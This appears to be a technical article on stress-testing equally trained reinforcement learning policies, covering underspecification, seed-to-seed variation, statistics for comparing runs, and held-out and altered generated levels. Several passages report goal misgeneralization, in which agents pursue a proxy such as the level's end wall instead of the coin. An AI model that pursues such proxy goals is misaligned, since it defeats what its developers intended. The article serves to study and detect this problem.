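# Stress tests for hidden behavioural differences among equally trained reinforcement learning policies

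## Why equally trained policies can behave differently

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a maze or a simulated robot arm, collects numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes. Running the same training procedure twice produces two policies, which may earn the same reward in training but act differently once the environment changes. A developer cannot detect this difference from training scores alone. A stress test evaluates a policy under conditions chosen to differ from training in a known way. Running one on several such policies can reveal their differences before anyone deploys them.

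*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses a small maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then walks to the far end, where a green goal lies on one side and a purple goal on the other. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, the wrong goal gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The return is the total reward over one attempt, or episode. The signal shows only in the starting cell, and two policies can earn the top return. One remembers the signal. The other takes the upper row after green and the lower row after purple, then picks the goal that goes with its row, so it doesn't need to remember the signal. Which policy a training run produces may depend on the seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of its experience. Policies count as equally trained when the same procedure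 produced them with different seeds and their training performance matches within a stated margin.

Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from the upper row to the lower or back. A policy that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal after sliding, but one that goes by the row heads for the wrong goal. The training distribution is the range of situations a policy meets in training and how often it meets each one. Once an agent has settled on its two paths in training, it is almost never in the lower row after a green signal, so that situation is off-distribution. Other changes to the environment can also put a policy in off-distribution situations. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the possible changes by the part of the environment they affect: where the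 agent starts, how the environment responds to its actions, what rewards it receives, and what it observes.

### Underspecification

A task is underspecified when two different rules can both earn the top score on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for supervised learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples and developers check it on held-back examples of the same kind. In the journal version (2022), which has the same title, they call a pipeline (the full procedure of training and checking) underspecified when it "can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". The definition also applies to reinforcement learning if policies replace predictors, since one training procedure can return many policies that score alike on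 its own validation but differ elsewhere.

One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simple epidemic model in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β and D separately. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Which pair the fitting produces depends on its starting value of D, and D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs with an identical fit to the early data could predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

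Underspecification is a different problem from misleading training data, which affects every model in the same way. If doctors have drawn ink around the skin lesions they think are cancerous, a classifier can perform well in training by relying on the ink, and retraining it with a new seed will not help. Underspecification shows up as variation between runs, so a developer who has trained only one model cannot see it.

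For their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Other corruptions produced less variation; for brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones, so the ordinary test score could not be used to choose a robust copy. Even on the ordinary images, two copies with nearly equal accuracy disagreed about 16% of the time on average. A larger model with far more pre-training was more accurate throughout, but its standard deviation still rose from 0.1 points on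 clean images to 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test.

- A **stratified** test splits an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the scores. Ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their last training stage varied more within some skin types than they did overall. For one type the variation looked systematic (p = 0.03); for another, sampling noise could explain it (p = 0.29).
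- A **shifted** test draws its cases from a new distribution. Ten equally trained classifiers of eye disease spread further apart on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set (p = 0.007).
- A **contrastive** test changes one thing in an input and compares the outputs. Language models rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to the same sentence about a woman and about a man. Across 100 models of nearly equal accuracy, the correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ran from 0.3 to 0.7.

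All three tests have equivalents for policies. In the maze, a tester could break down the returns by signal colour, run every episode on ice, or run the same episode with and without ice and compare the two routes.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The 50 image classifiers all learned from the same photographs, but reinforcement learning agents don't share a dataset, because each agent's actions determine which states it reaches and learns from next. Two runs that differ slightly in their first thousand steps go on to collect different experience.

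Suau and colleagues describe a problem they call policy confounding, in which the variables a policy uses to decide can predict rewards and next states only in the states that policy visits. In the maze, predicting these in every state requires both the signal and the location. Under the optimal policy, location alone is enough, because the policy itself makes location correlate with the signal. Suau and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish this from real knowledge of the task. An agent that walks to the green goal under its usual policy is certain to receive a reward of +1, but an agent placed there directly may receive +1 or −1, depending on a signal the policy no longer uses.

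They tested this with two common algorithms, averaging over ten seeds. PPO learns only from experience gathered by its current policy. Its return on the icy maze rose at first, then declined once the agents had committed to their paths. DQN also learns from a store of older experience. It stayed optimal on ice when the store held 100,000 steps, but declined too when it held only the last 10,000. Replacing a fifth of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random noise was not enough in a second maze, where the agent must fetch a key before it opens a door. These are tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how far the effect reaches in realistic settings. The averages also show how a run narrows its own data, but they don't measure how far separate runs diverge.

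Policies trained to imitate recorded behaviour can also pick up false correlations, but *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that the learner plays no part in creating them. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives further evidence that an agent's own data matter. In one experiment, two agents start from identical network weights, but one then learns only from data generated by a fixed copy of its own policy. That agent fails even to maintain its performance, probably because an agent that acts on a mistaken estimate soon experiences the consequences, while a passive learner does not. If so, each training run corrects the errors its own policy acts on but not others.

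In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) use the same feedback to make separate runs behave more alike. Policies that are close collect similar data, so their updates are similar and they stay close. Their method makes a policy act more randomly wherever two value estimates within one run disagree, which keeps separate runs near a common starting point. On 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude. However, their measure of divergence averages over the states that the trained policies visit, so two policies could score as nearly identical and still behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, such as on ice.

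Runs often differ in training return as well, and *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as lottery-like. Those differences are visible, but differences between runs with similar training scores are harder to detect. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports two such runs, in which an agent has to reach whichever goal it receives. One had an overall training score of 0.39 and evaluation success of 0.67, while the other had a training score of 0.40 and evaluation success of 0.43.

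### Three differences a test may reveal

If a stress test reveals a gap between two equally trained policies, that gap can mean quite different things, and the return alone is often not enough to tell which.

One policy may have lost its competence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

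Their second test kept the view intact and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the bot around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. The reward was not at fault, since training had rewarded only the correct order, but during training following the expert had always meant visiting the spheres in that order. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They define it as a case where, in a new setting, a model keeps the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. They provisionally count a model as having a capability if a little extra tuning would make it perform well. Behaviour fits a goal if an observer can describe it as doing that task well, so the definition makes no claim about desires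 inside the network. The distinction between capability and goal matters in practice, because an agent that stands still in this environment usually scores about zero, and the competent follower scored far below that. Changing only the seed can be enough to change the goal. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that agents differing only in seed headed for different objects in mazes with two candidates, and most of them still navigated well.

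Policies can also reach the same goal by different strategies. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a hole. Under some seeds, the arm learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This strategy carried no penalty in simulation, but it depended on exact timing and was prone to fail on the physical robot. Yin and colleagues now train several seeds, add random noise to the actions, and keep the policy that succeeds most often. They report that this score tracks real-world performance well, but they do not give figures for each seed.

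To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record more than reward. It is usually enough to also record whether the agent still moves efficiently, which object it reaches first and what route it takes.

### The taxi experiment

Policies can match exactly in training and still behave differently, as Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. In their task, a simulated taxi must pick up and deliver passengers without running out of fuel, and the episode ends after five jobs. The policy observes ten numbers, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the count of finished jobs. They used a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a formal description of a system, to find an optimal policy for the five jobs. They then recorded its action in every state and trained 100 neural networks to copy those actions,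 each with its own random seed.

They then compared the policies without sampling any episodes. Starting from the first state, their software looks up the policy's action, adds each possible next state and its probability to a map, and repeats this until no new states appear. The finished map covers everything the policy can do in the environment. The 100 policies produced ten distinct maps. The largest group, with 82 policies, was certain to finish five jobs. The other 18 policies fell short to varying degrees, some never finishing at all, so a check on the original task was enough to identify them.

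Gross and colleagues raised the number of jobs for five of the 82 policies. These five differed in how strongly each input influenced their choices. The table gives the probability of finishing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0 |
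| Average of the five | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Any member's action, best choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The count of finished jobs probably explains much of this. A sixth job gives each network a count that never occurred in training while a task was unfinished, so training did not determine the response. It is less clear whether the differences in how much each input influences the networks predict which networks fail, because Gross and colleagues report results on the longer tasks only for these five, which they chose because they differed.

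When the five policies voted on each action, they always succeeded at seven jobs, compared with a probability of 0.423 for a policy picked at random. At eight jobs the vote always failed, while policy 2 alone still had a 23% chance of success. The last row of the table shows a looser combination, which permits any action that at least one of the five would take. Its success probability stays at 1.0 up to ten jobs, but this is a best case, because the model checker has a full description of the longer task and picks the right action among those permitted. The right actions were therefore still among those the five policies would take, but no single policy or vote could pick them out.

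All 100 policies learned by imitation from one fixed dataset, so their actions could not affect their training data. The experiment therefore cannot show how often reinforcement learning runs diverge in this way, but it does show that different seeds alone can be enough to cause divergence. It also shows that testing within the training environment, however thorough, can miss differences, because the five policies' maps covered everything they could do there and were identical. One extra job distinguished policies 3 and 4 from the others, but telling policies 1, 2 and 5 apart took a seventh job.

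## Setting up and measuring a comparison across training runs

In the taxi task, a model checker could compute exactly what each policy would do. Most environments are too large for that, so a tester runs each policy for a limited number of episodes and compares the scores. Luck also affects those scores, so the tester has to separate its effects from real differences between the policies.

When researchers compare algorithms, they can mistake the effect of the random seed for a difference between the algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten agents on a simulated running task with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the agents into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed so clearly (p = 0.0016) that a reader could have taken them for two different algorithms. Some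 papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that on Atari 100k, a set of video games with a small training budget, average scores alone could support different conclusions from a fuller statistical analysis. They recommended reporting a range of uncertainty with every score.

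Both groups treat variation between runs as a nuisance that hides which algorithm is better, but a stress test of equally trained policies is meant to measure that variation.

### The procedure

1. Fix the code, the settings, the training environment and the length of training, and change only the seed.
2. Train n policies.
3. State a margin for training performance in advance, discard the policies outside it, and report how many that was.
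4. Run all the remaining policies in identical test situations.
5. Repeat some of the tests with the same policy, and use the repeats to separate between-run spread from evaluation noise.

What the seed controls depends on the training setup. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of robot policy. For the two trained from scratch, the seed set the initial weights and the order of the training data. For the two that started from a pretrained model, it set only the data order and the noise, so comparing runs with different seeds cannot show how much the results depend on the pretrained model.

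The margin in step 3 has to be wider than the noise in the training scores, or the tester will discard policies that scored low by chance. If it is too wide, weaker policies stay in, and their lower training scores could explain their failures under stress.

When every policy faces the same test situations, the tester can attribute a difference in scores to the policies rather than to an easier set of mazes. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, point out that an agent with a fixed seed in a deterministic simulator repeats its behaviour exactly. A tester can therefore run the same agent with and without a change in the environment and attribute the whole difference to the change. Their protocol uses ten seeds by default. They also warn against relying on averages. In their made-up example, three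 agents all average a return of 10 while conditions steadily worsen, but one of them starts highest and ends lowest, which the average conceals.

### What the other runs add

A developer who tests all the training runs, not only the policy it plans to ship, can see which behaviours the training procedure leaves undetermined. Suppose the chosen policy passes a test on ice, while six of the nine others fail it. The pass is still evidence about that policy, but the next retraining could easily produce one that fails. The developer also has reason to test the chosen policy further on ice, since it may have passed for a reason that won't hold on a different patch.

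If all ten policies pass, the training procedure probably determines that behaviour, at least for that test. The behaviour can still be wrong, because all ten can share a fault, as the skin classifiers that rely on ink marks do, so the developer still has to test the chosen policy thoroughly.

### Separating policies from luck

Suppose each policy makes K attempts at each of J situations. The score of policy i on attempt k at situation j is a sum of five parts:

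score = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much better or worse the policy is in general, and bⱼ is how easy the situation is. The term cᵢⱼ covers a policy that does unusually well or badly in one particular situation, and eᵢⱼₖ is the luck of a single attempt. Every policy faces the same situations, so bⱼ raises or lowers all the averages equally and drops out of the comparison. The expected variance between the policies' average scores is then

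var(a) + var(c)/J + var(e)/(JK)

The terms in a and c are real differences between policies on these situations, and the term in e is evaluation noise. The tester estimates the noise from repeated attempts and subtracts it. More attempts reduce the noise, but only more training runs give a better estimate of how much the runs differ.

Two policies can have the same average score and fail in different mazes. That difference is entirely in c, so a tester should keep the score for each situation. With only one attempt per situation, the tester cannot tell c from luck.

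The share of variance that comes from noise depends on what the tester measures. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without a memory in a grid world. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds in final test success for the agents with a memory, and 37% for those without. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task was much less reliable: noise accounted for 76% of its variance. Replaying the same saved policies with new random numbers changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Comparing scores is therefore safer than comparing verdicts.

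Policies trained the same way from different seeds can differ by much more than measurement noise. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), reinforcement learning with a fixed amount of exploration noise produced robot policies with success rates of 0.316, 0.472 and 0.511 from three seeds. This range is more than five times the standard deviation from rescoring. Three measurements of a single policy would typically span about 1.7 standard deviations, so measurement noise is an unlikely explanation. When a controller adjusted the exploration noise during training, three seeds scored between 0.564 and 0.589. The spread therefore depends on the training procedure, and a developer can reduce it.

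Evaluation noise can also be small. *WinDOM* (2026) describes a model that learns to locate items on a computer screen. Three repeats of one test each gave 278 correct answers out of 510, so the evaluation had no measurable noise. Three reinforcement learning runs that started from the same checkpoint finished within 0.9 percentage points of each other on every test. However, even a noiseless score on 510 fixed tasks can't establish with certainty how the model would score on 510 new ones.

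Training runs can differ widely even when the seed number explains little of the variance. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a grid of three batches of training data and eight seeds, in which the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the choice of batch and from a remainder that neither batch nor seed explained. If a seed does well on one batch and badly on another, that difference goes into the remainder, not the seed effect. In reinforcement learning each run gathers its own data, so the tester should treat the whole run, not the seed number, as the unit of comparison.

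The share of variance attributed to a factor such as training seed is hard to compare across studies, because it depends on what else the experimenters varied. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divides variance among task, settings, training seed and evaluation episode. When the analysis keeps only the best quarter of the settings, the shares for seed and episode rise because the settings vary less.

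### Four seeds on a robot arm

Cowling's study is an example of the calculation with very few episodes. A low-cost robot arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The policies learned by imitating recorded human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so their actions had no effect on their training data. One of the four kinds of policy was SmolVLA, a compact pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction. Cowling trained it with four seeds at each of five amounts of data and tested each resulting policy once on each of the same ten ball placements.

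If all four seeds had the same chance p of success, the number of successes in ten attempts would have a variance of about 10p(1 − p). At 50 demonstrations, the seeds scored 3, 9, 3 and 6, or 21 successes in 40 attempts, so we estimate p as 0.525. The expected variance is then 2.49, but the observed variance is 8.25. The table repeats the calculation for every amount of data.

| Demonstrations | Successes out of 10, by seed | Observed variance | Expected by chance |
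|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 3, 9, 3, 6 | 8.25 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 3, 4, 5, 2 | 1.67 | 2.28 |
| 200 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 6.25 | 2.34 |

At 50 demonstrations, subtracting the variance expected by chance from the observed variance leaves 5.76, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.4 successes out of ten. By this estimate, real differences between the policies account for about 70% of the observed variance. An exact test of whether all four policies have the same success rate gives p = 0.022.

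But that row is the most striking of the five, and Cowling does not correct for the number of tests. In three rows, the seeds varied less than chance predicts, so the subtraction gives a negative number, which means no detectable difference. Over all five rows, the spread was 1.6 times what chance would produce (p = 0.06). With four seeds and ten attempts each, only very large differences would be detectable.

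The chance figures also assume that attempts behave like independent coin flips. Cowling checked this on other policies by testing the same checkpoint twice on the same placements. Across twelve pairs of tests, the two scores differed by an average of 2.0 successes out of ten. The outcome changed on 40 of 120 placements, against 44 expected from independent flips, so the assumption looks reasonable overall. But Cowling did not retest SmolVLA, and one checkpoint of a different kind of policy, Diffusion Policy, scored 7 the first time and 2 when retested six days later. The SmolVLA tests were all run on one day, which at least rules out drift between days. Cowling estimates that the scores of two policies with ten attempts each must differ by about six before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

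Recording how far the arm got gave clearer evidence than success alone. The demonstrations open with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moves, and Cowling thinks some SmolVLA policies learned to stay still. At 200 demonstrations, the four seeds failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten attempts (p = 0.001). Once the arm was moving, their success rates were statistically indistinguishable. At 50 demonstrations, two seeds each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but one started nine times and usually failed later, while the other started only five times.

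Cowling omitted step 3 of the procedure, testing the final version of every policy without first matching their performance in training. The study therefore shows how to measure a difference and how weak the evidence from ten attempts is, but it can't show how often equally trained policies differ.

### How many runs to train

Some behaviours appear in only a few training runs. If a behaviour arises in a share q of runs, one run lacks it with probability 1 − q. The runs are independent, so n of them all lack it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

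1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 maze agents and, for a realistic value of q, one of them had a strong preference that no other agent shared.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance with 10 runs | Chance with 100 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 512 | 2% | 18% | about 1,530 |

If a behaviour arises in a small fraction q of training runs, about 3/q runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For q of about 0.2%, that is roughly 1,530 runs. Cowling reports that a SmolVLA run takes 2.7 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so 1,530 runs would take more than 4,100 hours before any testing. Ten runs are enough to find common differences but will nearly always miss rare ones. If none of the ten shows a behaviour, it could still arise in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence.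 The same calculation gives an upper bound on a policy's failure rate when no test episode fails.

The formula assumes that the tests always reveal the behaviour when a policy has it. If they reveal it with probability d, then qd replaces q, so detecting the behaviour only half the time roughly doubles the number of runs needed. q is also uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

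A rare behaviour is also unlikely to be in the one policy a developer ships. The number of runs matters more to a developer who retrains often, because each retraining is another chance for the behaviour to appear. If a behaviour appears in 1 in 512 runs, there is an 18% chance that at least one released policy will have had it after 100 retrainings.

### Comparing actions directly

Scores can match while actions differ, so a tester may want to compare the actions themselves. Hussing and colleagues define a measure for this, which they call inter-run variability. Their policies output a probability distribution over actions, and the measure takes four steps:

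1. Run all ten trained policies in the ordinary environment and pool the states they visit.
2. At each state in the pool, compute how far apart two policies' action distributions are.
3. Average over the pool.
4. Average over all pairs of policies.

Step 2 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(πᵢ(a|s)/πⱼ(a|s)) over actions a drawn from policy i in state s. It is zero when the two policies have identical action distributions in that state. Swapping the policies can change the result, so step 2 averages the divergences in both directions.

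When two policies each draw a single action from a bell-shaped distribution with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence between them is the squared difference between their mean actions divided by 2σ². If the means are 0.3 apart, the divergence is 4.5 when σ is 0.1 and 0.5 when σ is 0.3. Policies can therefore score as more alike just by acting more randomly. Because their method adds randomness, Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between the policies' actions over 100 steps. This distance fell too, which means the policies did become more similar.

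The pool contains only states that at least one policy reached in the ordinary environment. In the maze with the coloured signal, the pool therefore leaves out the lower row after a green signal, so the policy that remembers the signal and the one that goes by its row can have a divergence of zero and still behave differently on ice. Hussing and colleagues chose this design because they want to measure the behaviour that runs produce in their usual conditions. They acknowledge that a policy can vary greatly in off-distribution states and still be consistent along its usual paths.

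A stress test can apply the same divergence formula to a different pool of states. For example, the tester can collect states from episodes run on ice and compare all the policies on them. The result depends heavily on which states are included, and a large divergence doesn't always matter, since two different actions may lead to the same outcome.

### Populations made different on purpose

Training with more seeds is a slow way to find different policies when the differences are rare. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead train a set of policies to differ from the start. Their method, SMERL, uses one network with an extra input z, whose value selects the policy. A second network, the discriminator, predicts z from the states the agent visits. The policy earns a bonus when z is easy to predict, but only if its return in that episode is within ε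 of the best return that an ordinary agent achieved. The bonus thus favours different ways of doing the task well. In a simple navigation task, ordinary training produced nearly straight paths to the goal, while SMERL's six policies took distinct routes.

Kumar and colleagues then trained five such policies to move a simulated cheetah to a goal, and tested them by briefly applying a force to one joint. The table shows their returns; values closer to zero are better.

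| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 |
| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 |

Policies 1, 2, 4 and 5 have training returns within 15 points of each other. At a force of 300, policy 4 does about 1,016 points worse than policy 1, although it did better in training. The five policies differ little at a force of 100 and all do badly at 900, so testing only those two strengths would have missed most of the difference. Limiting the comparison to policies within 15 points of each other would have excluded policy 3, which had the worst return in training but the best at a force of 500. A developer choosing a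 policy to ship may therefore find the excluded ones worth testing too.

Kumar and colleagues built SMERL to make agents more robust, not to test them. In a changed environment, the agent tries each of its five policies once and keeps the one with the highest return. Across three simulated robots and three kinds of disturbance, this method did as well as or better than ordinary training with one policy or five. Kumar and colleagues also prove, for finite sets of states and actions, that every deterministic policy within ε of the best training return is optimal in some changed environment. The proof covers only environments whose best policy also earns close to the best return in the training environment and follows the same paths in both, which excludes large disturbances.

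In a stress test, such a population shows which kinds of behaviour are compatible with a high training return. It does not show how often ordinary training produces each kind, because the bonus changes those frequencies, and the formula for the number of runs therefore no longer applies. The bonus also depends on the states that policies visit in training. If two policies take the same paths through the maze, the discriminator cannot tell them apart, even if one remembers the signal and the other relies on its row, so the bonus does not reward SMERL for producing both.

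## Testing on held-out and altered generated levels

Comparing policies on identical test situations requires many situations, which a program can build for games and mazes. This technique, called procedural generation, turns random numbers into levels. Each level has its own seed, separate from the seed of a training run, and the same level seed always produces the same level. A tester can therefore train policies on some level seeds and hold back others for testing.

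Keeping test levels separate from training levels matters because policies can memorise the levels they train on. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on a single level of the game Zelda came close to the maximum score on it but often did worse than random play on other levels. Training on four levels barely helped. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe and colleagues found a large gap between training and test scores in random mazes, even with 20,000 training mazes. Zhang and colleagues analysed overfitting in standard algorithms in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

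Cobbe and colleagues later built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Researchers usually train agents on the first 200 levels of each game and then test them on the full range of levels, as in *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Held-out levels can reveal differences between policies as well as a general weakness. Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained 3,000 agents on 20 levels each of the Procgen game CoinRun and tested them on 500 new ones. They wanted to predict an agent's test score from its network weights, so they needed agents with varied scores. For a second game, they trained each agent on only one level, because they expected more training levels to pull the scores towards the average. If they are right, policies trained on fewer levels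 can differ more. A tester should record which levels each policy trained on, since an unlucky draw of levels can look like an effect of the run's seed.

### New levels and altered levels

New levels from the same generator keep any regularity built into it. If the generator always puts a coin at the right-hand end, a policy that runs to the right will score as well as one that goes for the coin, however many new levels the tester uses. To tell the two policies apart, the tester has to change the generator so that the coin appears elsewhere.

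In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare a true goal with a proxy goal that calls for much the same behaviour in training. In their example, a mouse should find the cheese in a maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the top left corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

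Suppose a share α of the generator's levels are distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal can lose nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Training that only gets within ε of the best average return may therefore produce such a policy if α is at most ε. In deployment, where a share β of levels are distinguishing, this policy can lose more than βC. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. The proof shows that such a policy can exist, but not how often training produces one.

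The same arithmetic limits a held-out test. If α = 0.01, a thousand new levels contain about ten distinguishing levels, and failing all ten lowers the average score by at most 0.01. A tester who keeps the score for each level can still notice that some policies fail on the same ten levels. If α = 0, no number of new levels will reveal the difference.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles,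 so they had kept their skills but misgeneralized the goal.

The behaviour was consistent across several seeds. Moving the coin therefore exposed a fault that the training procedure reliably produces, but it revealed little about differences between runs.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in a growing share of the training levels. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often it missed the coin and reached the end on levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the second failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

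That 2% is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in three maze games, using ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels. Agents kept failing until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing when the proxy was the corner, but 1% was enough when it was a dish that usually held the cheese. Langosco and colleagues used their own maze game, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarging the region. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

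Abdel Sadek and colleagues report averages over seeds, with eight seeds in the corner maze. Near the threshold, these averages don't show whether every run has partly learned to find the cheese or only some runs have learned to find it.

They also tested single policies on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places. Colouring each square by the return the policy earned when the cheese was there gives a map of where the policy succeeds and fails. Comparing these maps across seeds would show where equally trained policies differ.

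#### What the agent follows instead of the coin

An agent that ignores a moved coin could have learned to go right or to go to the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and in all of them it passed through and kept going right.

The agent's network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The agent's actions and the critic's estimates therefore depended on different proxies for the coin. Moving the coin showed that the policy didn't follow it, but it took a second alteration to identify what the policy followed instead.

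#### Coins taken by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the tester needs to know how often that happens. Langosco and colleagues used an estimate of how often an agent would collect an invisible coin as the baseline. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than they would have at this baseline rate.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline in *CoinRun*, a simple policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, while an agent trained in the standard way collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. With that many levels, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 3.63 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent does better because it avoids monsters, lava and dead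 ends, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. They note that their score is quite different from the earlier one. One of the earlier paper's authors confirmed to them that the baselines differed but considered their scoring reasonable.

The invisible coin seems the better comparison if the same trained agent plays both versions, because that keeps skill constant. A policy that survives longer passes more coins, so a skilled agent could beat the simple baseline without responding to the coin. A tester comparing equally trained policies should therefore measure a separate baseline for each one.

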